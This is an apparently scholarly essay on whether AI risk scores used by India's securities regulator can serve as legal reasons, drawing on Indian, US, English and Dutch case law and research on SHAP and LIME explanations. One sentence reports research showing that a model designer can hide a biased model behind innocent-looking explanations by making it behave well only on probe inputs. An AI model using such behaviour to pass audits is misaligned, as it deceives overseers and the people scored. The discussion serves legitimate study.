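Indian courts generally refuse to consider reasons that an authority adds after its order is challenged, though these are often better than the ones it first gave. In 1977 a mob disrupted the count in a parliamentary constituency in Punjab, and the Election Commission ordered a fresh poll. In *Mohinder Singh Gill* (1978), which challenged that decision, Justice Krishna Iyer wrote that courts must judge an order by the reasons stated in it, and that an authority cannot add to them later by affidavit. Otherwise, an order that was bad when made could become good by the time it reached court. "Orders are not like old wine becoming better as they grow older," he wrote. The Court left the dispute over the election itself to be decided in an election petition.

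American law has a similar rule, from *Chenery* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought its shares while the US Securities and Exchange Commission was considering the company's reorganisation. The Commission refused to let them convert those shares into stock in the new company, and said that earlier court decisions on the duties of trustees required the refusal. The Supreme Court read those decisions differently. The Commission's lawyers also argued that its own experience of reorganisations justified the refusal, but the Court would not consider this argument because the Commission had not relied on it. Congress had given that judgment to the Commission, so neither its lawyers nor a court could make it instead.

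The Commission ruled against the managers again, this time relying on its experience, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1947. Critics can fairly say that the rule sometimes only delays the result, but the second decision contained a judgment that the Commission had actually made, and the managers were able to challenge it.

In *Regents* (2020), an agency tried to improve its reasons during the litigation. In 2017 the acting head of Homeland Security ended a programme that shielded people brought to the United States as children from deportation, saying it was unlawful. A judge found this explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to provide a better one. The new Secretary stood by the original decision and added policy reasons. Chief Justice Roberts held that an agency may explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision with new reasons, but may not add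 new reasons to the old decision. The Court then found the original decision arbitrary, partly because the department had ignored how much people had come to depend on the programme. Justice Kavanaugh objected that the rule should block only arguments invented by lawyers, not an explanation signed by the head of the agency.

English courts are somewhat more flexible. Since *Ermakov* (1996), they have allowed officials to clarify their reasons in evidence, but generally not to replace them.

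SEBI met the same difficulty in the TruCap takeover. In May 2025 a broking company agreed to buy control of the lender TruCap, so it also had to make an offer to the other shareholders. It ended the deal in September, claiming that TruCap's net worth had fallen by more than 20%, and asked to withdraw the offer. A SEBI assistant manager refused in an email that set out one regulation. In a letter of January 2026, SEBI then gave the broking company seven working days to send out the offer, without mentioning its request or the legal note it had supplied.

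On appeal, SEBI filed a detailed reply, and its counsel argued that the bidder had never told investors about the condition it was now relying on. In *Marwadi Chandarana Intermediaries Brokers Ltd. Versus Securities and Exchange Board of India* (2026), the Securities Appellate Tribunal set aside both the email and the January letter and told SEBI to issue a reasoned order, without examining whether counsel's argument was right. The judgment has the same effect as *Gill*, though it does not cite that case. The tribunal has wide powers and could perhaps have decided the matter itself, but it held that permission to withdraw was for SEBI to grant or refuse, which resembles the reasoning in *Chenery*.

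The rule has exceptions. In *Shyam Kumar* (2010), a case about cheating in a railway recruitment exam, the Supreme Court of India considered later material because of the wider public interest.

The rule also stops a regulator from defending a weak order with a risk score first produced on appeal. It does not expose a score that the officer used but left out of the order, since judges rarely look behind the stated reasons. The US Supreme Court did look behind them in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Commerce Secretary had said that a citizenship question in the census would help to enforce voting-rights law, but internal documents showed that he had wanted the question before he looked for a reason. The challengers could show this only because the trial judge had let them go beyond the usual record.

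### How American courts review agencies' models

American judges have long reviewed computer models, mostly in challenges to environmental rules. In *Small Refiner* (1983), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that an agency may rely on a model if it explains the model's assumptions and methods, and that it must defend the model fully if someone challenges it. The judges require a rational relationship between the model and the reality it is meant to represent, but they do not expect the model to be exact.

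An agency can fail this test by applying a reasonable model to a case it doesn't fit. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the Environmental Protection Agency used a general model of how pollutants spread through the air to classify an industrial chemical as high-risk. The model treated the chemical as a gas, though it is not a gas at ordinary temperatures. The court rejected the classification without having to decide whether the model worked for other substances.

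Predictions can also conflict with known facts. In *Appalachian Power* (2001), the agency had forecast how heavily each state's power stations would be used in 2007 and based pollution limits on the forecasts. Some states had passed their forecast levels years before 2007. The court required the agency to explain the mismatch, but did not hold that the forecasts were wrong. The agency explained it, and the same court accepted the forecasts in 2004. Judges can therefore test a model, without rebuilding it, by comparing its output with what has happened and asking the agency to explain any mismatch.

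Courts can check a model only if the agency discloses enough about it. In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association* (2007), the court struck down parts of a rule on lorry drivers' hours because the regulator had revealed the method behind its crash-risk model too late for anyone to comment on it. Most cases of this kind concern general rules, for which American agencies usually have to publish a proposal and answer the public's comments. A trader who faces an individual penalty has no such chance to comment, and may not know that a model was used.

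The closest American parallel to a risk score is probably the Hazard Ranking System, a formula that gives polluted sites a score out of 100. The Environmental Protection Agency can put a site that scores at least 28.5 on its national list of clean-up priorities. Listing a site doesn't require anyone to pay, but owners can still challenge it in court. In *Tex Tin* (1993), the owner of a Texas smelter had its site removed from the list because the agency had answered evidence about the waste at that site with general studies.

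### Appeals against SEBI in 2025–26

SEBI's annual report gives the outcomes of appeals to the tribunal for the last two financial years, which end in March:

| Outcome | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 308 | 135 |
| SEBI's order upheld with modifications | 42 | 88 |
| Allowed | 23 | 47 |
| Sent back to SEBI | 21 | 28 |
| Withdrawn | 28 | 25 |
| Total disposed of | 422 | 323 |
| Pending at year end | 960 | 1,066 |

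Excluding withdrawn appeals, the tribunal changed, overturned or sent back 55% of the orders in 2025–26, up from 22% a year earlier. This rise does not necessarily mean that SEBI's orders got worse, because one dispute can produce several appeals, as Bombay Dyeing's did, and the mix of cases varies from year to year. The figures also do not show which errors led to these outcomes.

New appeals fell from 533 to 429, but the backlog grew. At the 2025–26 rate, the tribunal would need more than three years to clear it even if nobody filed another appeal. Under the SEBI Act, the tribunal is supposed to try to finish each case within six months. Bombay Dyeing waited about four years, according to Mint. One lawyer blamed the backlog mainly on a shortage of tribunal members, and another told the newspaper that a person accused of insider trading may lose their job and struggle to find a new one while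 the case is undecided.

Appeals mostly catch orders that are too harsh. Mint reported that SEBI completed adjudication proceedings against 640 people and firms in 2025–26 and imposed no monetary penalty on 123 of them. Few of those 123 would have had a reason to appeal. SEBI's Board can re-examine an adjudicating officer's order, normally within three months, and raise the penalty, so SEBI is the main check on orders that are too lenient.

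### Decisions that the tribunal cannot hear

The tribunal hears appeals only against orders, and for a time it read that word to include everything that SEBI issued. In 2005 SEBI sent a circular telling the depositories, which hold investors' shares electronically, not to charge people for moving their holdings to another account, and one depository appealed. The Supreme Court of India held in 2017 that only quasi-judicial orders can be appealed to the tribunal, and that the depository would have to challenge the circular by judicial review. One indication was that the time limit for appeals runs from the day a person receives a copy of the order, and circulars are not delivered to people individually.

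Justice Nariman also cited a case about a government Collector who heard objections to the taking of land and reported to the government. The report was administrative, even though the Collector had to hear the objections first, because it only made recommendations. A risk score is even further from a decision, so it is very unlikely to count as an order by itself.

In the TruCap case, the tribunal judged SEBI's letter by its effect rather than its label, calling it "akin to an 'order'" because it would force the bidder to buy shares. Aggarwal and Patel, in *Communication breakdown*, welcome the result but criticise the reasoning. They argue that SEBI's other decisions may need no reasons if the duty to give them applies only to communications that resemble an order, but that the distinction between SEBI's functions disappears if every communication with serious consequences resembles one.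 They propose that the Securities Markets Code require reasons for all regulatory action. A regulator would probably reply that explaining an alert to its target teaches the target how to avoid the next one.

The tribunal cannot review the steps that start a case. Five stockbrokers rented space for their servers inside the National Stock Exchange, which gave them faster connections. SEBI's adjudicating officer found that they had committed no fraud but penalised them for other breaches, and they paid. SEBI had meanwhile asked a business school to re-examine the matter, and in 2023 it sent the brokers new show-cause notices that proposed to take away their alleged gains. The tribunal dismissed their appeals in February 2026. It held that even a notice issued through a "wrong assumption of power" is not an order, so it cannot be appealed (Soman, 2026, *SAT Reiterates Show Cause Notices Are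 Not Appealable*). The choice of the business school was an administrative decision outside the tribunal's jurisdiction, according to Business Standard's *NSE co-location case* (2026).

The tribunal left the brokers free to seek relief elsewhere. A High Court can review a show-cause notice, but the Supreme Court said in *Kunisetty Satyanarayana* (2006) that High Courts should ordinarily wait for the final decision, except in rare cases such as a notice issued wholly without jurisdiction. SEBI also does not have to justify its choice of target at the next stage, when it appoints an adjudicating officer. In December 2025 the Delhi High Court held that this appointment is an administrative step that merely begins the inquiry. It overturned an earlier ruling that SEBI must first record an opinion that there were grounds for an inquiry.

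An accused company may not be able to see how SEBI selected it. Madhyam Agrivet asked for SEBI's internal notes and the messages between its departments, arguing that these could have influenced the decision. The tribunal refused because the notes were steps towards an investigation report that the company would receive. In October 2025 the Supreme Court declined to interfere, but said SEBI would have to hand over any document it relied on. If SEBI uses a score to select a company and then proves the case with trading records, it can say it did not rely on the score.

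SEBI already uses software at these early stages. A tool called InfoMerge searches trading logs and customer records for suspicious patterns and uses AI to write summary reports. It also drafts the internal note for appointing an investigator and generates summonses. Another system, Project Sudarsan, scans social media for fraudulent investment advice and assigns risk scores. It flagged more than 20,000 items between its launch in November 2025 and the end of the financial year. SEBI took up 402 investigations in 2025–26 but does not state in its annual report how many began with a software alert.

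A wrongly selected trader can still win eventually, as Mokashi did, but only after years under suspicion. An appeal is also unlikely to reveal whether a rightly penalised trader was selected unfairly. According to Moneylife, SRBC's case came from a complaint by Infibeam, which had tried to make SRBC resign as auditor after SRBC asked about a whistleblower's allegations. The tribunal cancelled the penalty because SEBI had misread the regulation. If SEBI had read it correctly, Infibeam's motive would probably not have given SRBC a ground of appeal.

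The Securities Markets Code would not close this gap. *Standing Committee Report Summary The Securities Markets Code, 2025* (Joseph, 2026) reports that the Bill lists the kinds of order that people can appeal, and that in July 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended allowing appeals against any order of SEBI or an adjudicating officer. Even under the committee's version, a trader could not appeal against a score that merely starts an investigation, because the score is not an order.

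## Can a model's score serve as a reason?

An officer could state in the order that a model rated the trader's account 0.75 out of 1 for insider trading, and cite that rating as a ground for the penalty. The trader would then at least know that a model played a part, but disclosure would not settle whether the rating is a reason.

It is easy to confuse how the model produced its output, why the officer reached the decision, and what justifies the decision in law. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, give the example of a lactose-intolerant person who turns down cake because they mistakenly believe it contains milk. Brain activity caused the refusal. The belief about milk was the person's own reason, which philosophers call a motivating reason. But nothing justified the refusal, because the cake contained no milk.

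In the trader's case, the model's arithmetic explains why the score is 0.75, and trust in the model may explain why the officer signed the order. But the penalty is justified only if the evidence shows that the trader broke the insider-trading rules. Neither explanation, however complete or honest, would show whether the trader broke them.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that administrative law looks mainly for the officer's motivating reasons, and that an officer who relies on an opaque model has too few of them to give. They consider the defence that the agency can explain how it designed and tested the model. They compare such an agency to an official who refuses someone a benefit and, when asked why, explains only who appointed her, under which law, and how carefully she avoids bias. Her answer may justify letting her decide, but the applicant still doesn't know why she refused.

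The other defence is that human brains are opaque too. Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that people ask an official what considerations she relied on, not which neurons fired, and can criticise her answer because they think in broadly the same way as she does. She may lie or deceive herself, but Sarid and Ben-Zvi do not accept that this makes human reasoning as unintelligible as a neural network's.

Internet Policy Review's *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* objects that legal justification does not have to come from anyone's motivation. This seems right for a penalty order. If emails prove that the trader had inside information, they justify the penalty whatever led the officer to look for them. But the officer can then give the emails as the reason for the penalty, without relying on the score.

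### Group patterns and individual findings

A model trained on past cases detects that accounts with certain features belonged to offenders more often than other accounts did. This pattern describes a group, but a quasi-judicial order needs a finding about what one party did. That party may share every feature with past offenders without having done the same thing.

Eric Loomis objected to the use of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, in his sentencing. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argued that the judge had relied on the general risk of defendants like him and had not considered him as an individual. In *Rhodes v. State*, an Indiana appeal court similarly feared that a standard scoring model would undercut the trial judge's duty to fit the sentence to the offender.

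A model's score is connected to the event differently from evidence such as an email, even if all evidence rests on generalisations. A tribunal believes an eyewitness, for example, partly because eyewitnesses in good light are usually right. But an email that forwards unpublished results exists because somebody forwarded them, whereas a score based on resemblance to past offenders would be just as high if this trader had bought the shares for an innocent reason. The trader can also challenge the email, perhaps by showing that it went to a dead address, but can say little to rebut a resemblance.

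### What a flag supports when offenders are rare

Suppose a regulator uses a model to screen 100,000 trading accounts, of which 200 are manipulative. The model flags 90% of the manipulative accounts and 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |
| Total | 1,178 | 98,822 | 100,000 |

Precision is low again because honest accounts far outnumber manipulative ones. Of the 1,178 flagged accounts, 180 are manipulative, so a flag is right about 15% of the time. The model classifies 99% of all accounts correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would classify 99.8% correctly.

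The flag is still useful because it raises the chance that an account is manipulative from one in 500 to better than one in seven. Investigators would need to examine six or seven flagged accounts to find one manipulator, compared with about 500 accounts picked at random. That is a good reason to open an inquiry, particularly if the first step is a discreet review of the trading logs that does not affect the account holder. A formal investigation of every flag would be harder to defend, and probably impossible because SEBI took up only 402 investigations in 2025–26.

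A flag on its own cannot support a penalty. If the regulator fined everyone the model flagged, 85% of those fined would be innocent. A flag therefore falls far short of even the civil standard of proof, which requires only that a fact be more likely than not. To meet that standard, the model would have to flag fewer than 180 honest accounts, an error rate below 0.18%.

A more accurate model would not remove the difficulty. Suppose it flagged the 180 manipulative accounts and only 60 honest ones, so that three in four flags were correct. The regulator could then write 240 orders, each stating that the party was 75% likely to be guilty. Sixty of those orders would punish honest traders, and the tribunal could not tell which ones from the reasons given, because they would be identical in all 240.

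### Why a breakdown of the score does not prove insider trading

Regulators often accompany a score with a model explanation, an account of what moved the output. The most common type is additive. It starts from a baseline, usually the average score of a set of comparison accounts, and assigns each factor an amount, so that the amounts add up to the difference between the score and the baseline. For our trader it might look like this:

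| Part of the score | Amount | What SEBI would still have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.10 | Nothing, since this describes other accounts |
| Trade timing | +0.45 | That price-sensitive information existed and was still unpublished |
| Contact with an insider | +0.25 | That the trader had the information or access to it |
| Trading history | −0.05 | Nothing, since past habits are not part of the breach |
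| Score | 0.75 | |

The sum is correct, but the order contains no finding that the trader did anything wrong. A score of 0.75 means a 75% probability of guilt only if tests show that about three-quarters of the accounts with that score belong to guilty traders.

The right-hand column comes from India's insider-trading regulations of 2015, as the Supreme Court of India (2022) set them out in *Balram Garg v. SEBI*. An insider may not trade in a company's listed securities while in possession of unpublished price-sensitive information. SEBI has to prove possession unless the trader is a "connected person", such as a director of the company, in which case the trader has to disprove it. Frequent communication with the company's officers can make someone a connected person if it allows access to the information. An officer who relies on contact therefore has to find out how frequent it was and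 what it gave access to. A model's "contact" factor might record only a shared surname or address.

SEBI accused Balram Garg, the managing director of the jewellery company PC Jeweller, of passing information to relatives who then traded in its shares. SEBI's own decision-maker had found that the relatives were not connected persons. The Securities Appellate Tribunal accepted that nobody had direct evidence of a tip, but inferred one on the balance of probabilities. The Supreme Court overturned the decision. The relatives had fallen out with Garg's side of the family well before the events, and SEBI had no material showing frequent communication between them. eCourtsIndia's *Shivani Gupta vs. Securities And Exchange Board Of India* reproduces the passage in which the judges held that the tribunal was wrong to treat the relatives as insiders because of the pattern and timing of their trades.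 A model that scored timing and family ties would probably have given the relatives high scores.

The Court's earlier decision in *Kishore Ajmera* was more favourable to SEBI. According to SCC Online, it allowed SEBI to prove insider trading with circumstantial evidence, including the pattern and timing of trades, if that evidence leads to an "irresistible inference" that someone passed on the information. IndiaCorpLaw's *Supreme Court Clarifies Evidentiary Burden in Insider Trading Cases* (2022) concludes that SEBI can still use such evidence after *Garg*, but needs more than pattern and timing to show that the trader received a tip.

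A Supreme Court ruling of August 2026 makes SEBI's task easier once it has proved that a trader had inside information. The chairman of Tara Jewels and two other directors had sold shares before the company disclosed a quarterly loss of about 1.67 billion rupees. The tribunal cleared them because they had sold to support a financial restructuring. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Holds That Trading While In Possession Of Unpublished Price Sensitive Information Attracts The Presumption Of Insider Trading* reports that the Court restored SEBI's finding. If an insider trades while holding such information, the law presumes that the information motivated the trade, and neither a good commercial purpose nor the absence of profit is a defence. SEBI must still prove that the insider had the information before the presumption applies, and a high score does not prove that.

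### How feature attribution and counterfactuals work

Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, distinguish global explanations, which describe how a whole model works, from local ones, which cover a single output. A party to a case mostly wants a local explanation. The usual methods for producing one for an opaque model involve changing the inputs and observing how the output changes.

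Feature attribution divides the score among the inputs. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It computes what the model would predict from only some of the facts about the trader, with the rest filled in from comparison accounts. It then measures how much adding each fact changes the prediction, and averages that change over every order in which the facts could be added.

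Suppose our model gives a score of 0.10 with no information about the trader, 0.40 with only the trade timing, 0.20 with only the contact with an insider, and 0.80 with both. Timing adds 0.30 if it comes first (0.40 − 0.10) and 0.60 if it comes after the contact (0.80 − 0.20), for an average of 0.45. By the same method, contact gets the average of 0.10 and 0.40, which is 0.25. If the trading history lowers the score by 0.05 regardless of the other inputs, the result is exactly the breakdown in the table.

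The breakdown also hides an interaction between timing and contact. Alone, timing raises the score by 0.30 and contact by 0.10. When both are present, the score rises by a further 0.30, which SHAP splits equally between them. An officer who read "trade timing: +0.45" would naturally think the timing was damning by itself, although without the contact this account would have scored no more than 0.40.

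LIME, another popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs them through the model, and fits a straight-line formula to the results. The formula approximates the model's output for similar cases.

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have produced a different outcome. If the regulator flags accounts that score 0.50 or more, our trader could learn that the account would have scored 0.35 without the contact, too low to be flagged. Agarwal accepts counterfactuals as one way to meet the Indian duty to give reasons, because they concern the individual case and require no technical knowledge. He also favours them because they keep the model's workings hidden, so that people cannot game it.

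Counterfactuals are useful to someone who can apply again, such as a borrower who learns how much more income would have secured the loan. They are less useful to a trader accused of something in the past. Several can also be true at once. For example, the score would have been 0.15 without the suspicious timing, so the regulator could pick whichever statement it found convenient. Agarwal is probably also too optimistic about gaming, because a manipulator who learns which change would have avoided the flag can make that change next time. The statement about contact describes only the model and does not address the legal question of what the trader learned from the insider.

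### When after-the-fact explanations are unstable or unfaithful

In practice, the breakdown may not describe the model accurately. An exact SHAP calculation has to consider every combination of factors, and the number of combinations doubles with each factor added, so software usually estimates the result from random samples. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran the same estimate repeatedly on the same model and the same person. In one example, a credit model refuses "Alice" a loan. The first run attributes the refusal mainly to the size of the loan, her existing credit lines and the loan's duration. The second run, with the prediction unchanged, attributes it mainly to her savings, her current account and her credit history.

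Alice's case is extreme. On the German dataset from which it comes, and on a small medical dataset, the usual leading factor stayed first in 96–97% of runs. But on a much larger set of 45,000 credit records, the leading factor differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. These figures are for a neural network and samples of 100 comparison records, a number commonly used in SHAP's tutorials. A better sampling method reduced the 42.9% to 32%. Explanations could be unstable even when confidence in the prediction was high. Summarising the comparison records into clusters made the results far more stable, but often moved them away from what the full records would have given, so an agency that always gets the same explanation cannot assume that it is right.

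The way an agency stores its data can also affect how a score is explained. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, then replaced people's exact ages with the midpoints of age bands without retraining the model. Depending on the bands, the SHAP figure for age changed by a large amount for 45–94% of the 120 people he examined, without any change in the predicted category. Part of this change is legitimate, since the model received a different age. The order of importance of the factors barely changed. An officer could therefore write fairly safely that age was an important factor, but not that it contributed 0.12.

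Retraining is another source of instability. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) points out that SHAP's mathematical guarantees hold only for a fixed model. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026), researchers generated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula and trained several models on them. All the models predicted well, but SHAP ranked the factors in different orders. A regulator that chose one of several equally accurate models would also be choosing, unintentionally, the reasons it later gave.

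Some of the alarm about disagreement between attribution methods is overdone. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a proof that no method can have every property on a short list of desirable ones, so some disagreement is unavoidable. It also warns that two methods often disagree because they measure different things from different baselines, in which case both may be right. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME failed only about 14% of the applicable checks of how explanations respond to changed inputs, and concluded that they identify the top factors correctly in most cases.

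That record may be good enough for engineers looking for faults in a model. It is less reassuring in an order, where the trader has only one explanation and cannot tell whether it is one of the bad ones. Patel mentions research by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a dishonest designer can also hide a biased model behind innocent-looking SHAP and LIME explanations. These methods probe a model with artificial cases that mix facts from different people, and the designer can make the model behave well on those cases and badly on real ones.

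### Models that people can read directly

Since explanations of opaque models may be inaccurate, Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* argues that a right to an explanation is workable only with models that people can interpret without a separate explanation. For example, a points system could give an account two points for a large purchase within three days before an announcement and one point for a recorded call to a company officer, and flag the account at three points. Anyone with the rule and the data could recalculate the result, and a trader who made no such call could say so.

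Researchers disagree about how much accuracy an agency loses by using an interpretable model. Sarid and Ben-Zvi cite Rudin and Radin, who report that interpretable models predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, but also cite others who see a clear trade-off between performance and intelligibility. The answer probably depends on the data. Short lists of facts about people, such as age and previous convictions, leave less for a complex model to discover than millions of trading messages do. An agency could find out for its own task by building both kinds of model and comparing their errors.

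An interpretable model lets people challenge the calculation, but it does not turn a correlation into a legal reason. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* that small formulas could capture the decisions of the judges they studied. Even a formula that predicted every ruling would not justify any of them. If a judge usually detains defendants who have missed a court date, the missed date is a good reason only if the law makes it relevant to detention. The same is true of the two points for a well-timed purchase. The advantage of the points system is that a tribunal can see the factor and decide whether the law allows it.

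### A score as evidence

A DNA laboratory reports a match and how often such matches occur by chance, and the court weighs that report with the other evidence to decide guilt. A regulator could treat a score in the same way, as one piece of evidence whose error rate and relevance it has to demonstrate. This would avoid most of the objections above, because the officer's reason for the penalty would be a finding of fact, supported in part by the score, rather than the score itself.

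Courts have accepted risk scores on roughly these terms. The Indiana Supreme Court held that judges could use them to supplement other sentencing evidence because they were a statistically valid way to forecast reoffending. Loomis also lost, though according to Agarwal the court allowed COMPAS only as one factor among many. These programs are also good at forecasting. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the research, found that criminal-justice risk instruments have meaningful predictive power, but that the evidence for this is thinner than people sometimes assume.

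Excluding scores also has a drawback if the alternative is an officer's hunch. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl collected evidence that simple statistical rules predicted human behaviour better than trained experts did, and later studies have mostly agreed. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that this is true almost by definition when people judge predictions only by their average accuracy, since that is what statistical rules optimise. This is a good argument for using scores to allocate inspectors, but a weaker one for using them in penalty decisions, because an appeal tribunal has to get one trader's case right, whatever the regulator's average accuracy.

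How much a score should count depends on what else the officer knows. In the screening example, a flag was nearly worthless as sole proof, but it can strongly support a case that already has other evidence. A manipulative account is 90 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one (90% against 1%). Suppose that separate evidence, such as a witness statement, has already raised the chance that a trader is guilty to one in five, which is odds of one to four. Multiplying those odds by 90 gives 22.5 to one, or a chance of about 96%.

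But the multiplication is valid only if the error rate stays at 1% for people in that trader's position, and it often won't. If well-timed trades made the officer suspicious and the model also relies on them, it will flag honest traders under suspicion far more often than honest traders in general. If it flags half of those honest suspects, a flag is only 1.8 times as likely for a guilty suspect as for an innocent one, and the probability of guilt rises from 20% to 31%. An officer who reports both the timing and the score has largely counted the same evidence twice. A DNA test is different because its result does not depend on the facts that made the police suspicious.

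The regulator would also need to know what its model had learned to predict. A model trained on SEBI's past orders estimates which accounts resemble those that SEBI penalised, including any whose penalties the tribunal later cancelled. Its measured error rate would then be how often it disagrees with SEBI, and would not measure how often SEBI was right.

Relevance is easier to establish for some outputs than for others. A statistical estimate of how far an announcement moved the share price bears directly on whether the information was price-sensitive, which SEBI has to prove. A general score for "insider trading" bears only loosely on each element of the case. Some evidence may be objectionable even when it is accurate. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) accepts programs that match DNA samples or authenticate camera footage, but objects to crime predictions based on a neighbourhood's history,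 because their accuracy depends on patterns that would probably disappear in a just society.

An expert witness has to explain their test and answer questions about it. A score likewise deserves weight only if the affected party can probe it in a similar way, which depends on how much of the model the law lets them see. An officer who relies on a score should be able to name the fact it helps to prove, give its error rate among people already under suspicion, and identify the evidence that does not overlap with it. For our trader's score of 0.75, the officer would need to find out what was said during the contact with the insider.

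## Must the affected person be shown how the model works?

To contest a risk score, a trader first has to find the mistake in it. The data might include somebody else's trade, the model might rest on a doubtful assumption, or the software might have miscalculated, and detecting each error requires different material. Courts have disagreed about how much of that material an authority must hand over. They have tended to require more when the model's output largely decided the outcome and the affected person had no other way to test it.

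### Running the model and repeating the calculation

The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) advised the health service in England on which drugs were worth their cost. It used a computer model to assess drugs for Alzheimer's disease, and gave only limited approval to Aricept, which Eisai manufactured. During the consultation, NICE sent Eisai a read-only copy of the model, so the company could see the figures but could not change them to test the effect on the result.

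In 2008 the Court of Appeal held that NICE had acted unfairly by withholding the working version of the model. Lord Justice Richards accepted that NICE had been remarkably open in other respects. But he thought that the refusal put companies at a significant disadvantage in challenging the model's reliability, and that with access they might find weaknesses nobody had noticed. According to Legal Action Group's summary of the case, *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE*, administrative difficulty should not usually outweigh fairness. PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling* reports that all the consultees, not only Eisai, were to get the working model and 42 days to examine it and comment.

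A working copy lets people test a model without studying how it is built. They might find that a small change in one assumption makes a worthwhile drug poor value for money, which a reader of the formulas could easily miss. NICE would then need good evidence for that assumption. Still, the case concerned consultation on general guidance, and NICE had already accepted that the process should be transparent. The judges did not find the model wrong or tell NICE to change its advice.

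Teachers in Houston, Texas, wanted to check scores that could lead to them losing their jobs. The school district used software from a private company, SAS, to compare the growth in each teacher's pupils' test results with the state average. The software divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorted teachers into five bands, with those below −2 in the lowest. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract. It also aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers rated ineffective.

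SAS treated its code as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district, which did not check the scores it received. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (S.D. Tex. 2017), the teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would get, and still could not reproduce the scores. The software compared teachers with each other, so one wrong score could alter everyone else's, and a teacher would need the data behind all the scores to verify one. The district had told teachers that it could not recalculate a single score because it would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which might change other teachers' results.

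The court followed an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples were destroyed before the controllers could have them tested. The controllers knew the laboratory's general methods and could cross-examine its director, but the appeal court held that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, required a chance to run their own test. The Houston teachers likewise had a description of the method but could not repeat it.

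The teachers' victory was limited. The court allowed their claim of unfair procedure to proceed toward trial but dismissed their claim that the scores were an irrational way to judge teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". A right to check how scores are calculated therefore does not guarantee that they measure teaching well. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reported that the parties then settled, so the procedural claim never reached trial. The American Federation of Teachers claimed in a statement that the settlement in practice ended the dismissal of teachers based on these scores, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard.

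### A secret score with warnings attached

Eric Loomis objected both to being sentenced based on group patterns and to the secrecy of COMPAS. Its developer, Northpointe, did not disclose how the program weighed the facts about him. To challenge the secrecy, Loomis relied on a case in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on information that the defence never saw.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that Loomis had seen the same COMPAS report as the sentencing judge. It listed 21 questions and answers, including how often the police had arrested him. He could correct a wrong answer or argue that other facts contradicted the score. But checking the answers would not show him whether the program gave arrests too much weight or contained a coding error. Even the two sides disagreed about whether COMPAS treated being male as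 a risk factor or only compared men with other men. The court allowed the use of gender without settling that disagreement.

The court attached conditions. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must warn that:

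- the developer keeps the weights secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies suggest that the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and it needs regular monitoring
- its developers did not design it for sentencing.

These warnings are a weak substitute for disclosure. A judge who reads that the weights are secret knows to be careful but cannot tell whether this defendant's score is too high or too low, or by how much. Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The lawyers could answer few of the judges' questions about how it worked. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court had refused it without explanation.

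Loomis lost largely because the score had supposedly counted for little. The trial judge said later that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that the score had received little or no weight. At sentencing, though, the judge had given the risk assessment as one reason for refusing probation. Houston's school district also argued that its score was only one factor, but the Texas court did not believe that a hearing officer could freely ignore a number on which the district had based its dismissal targets. If access depends on how much a score counted, a decision-maker can avoid disclosure by playing down the score afterwards. Indian courts, which generally refuse to consider reasons supplied after an order, might have given the trial judge's later statement less weight.

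### Publishing the assumptions behind a permit tool

A Dutch case shows that disclosure can also matter to people who object to a decision in someone else's favour. An environmental group challenged permits for six farms because nitrogen from farming harms protected peatland. Under a national programme that began in 2015, the authorities had to use software called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen a project would deposit and how much of the remaining allowance to give it.

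In *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), the Raad van State, the highest administrative court in the Netherlands, accepted that partly automated decisions could be efficient but warned that objectors might face a "black box" and so be at a disadvantage in court. It required the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the programme in full, in good time and without waiting for a request. Objectors had to be able to assess this material, or have somebody assess it for them, and the judge had to be able to use it to review the permits.

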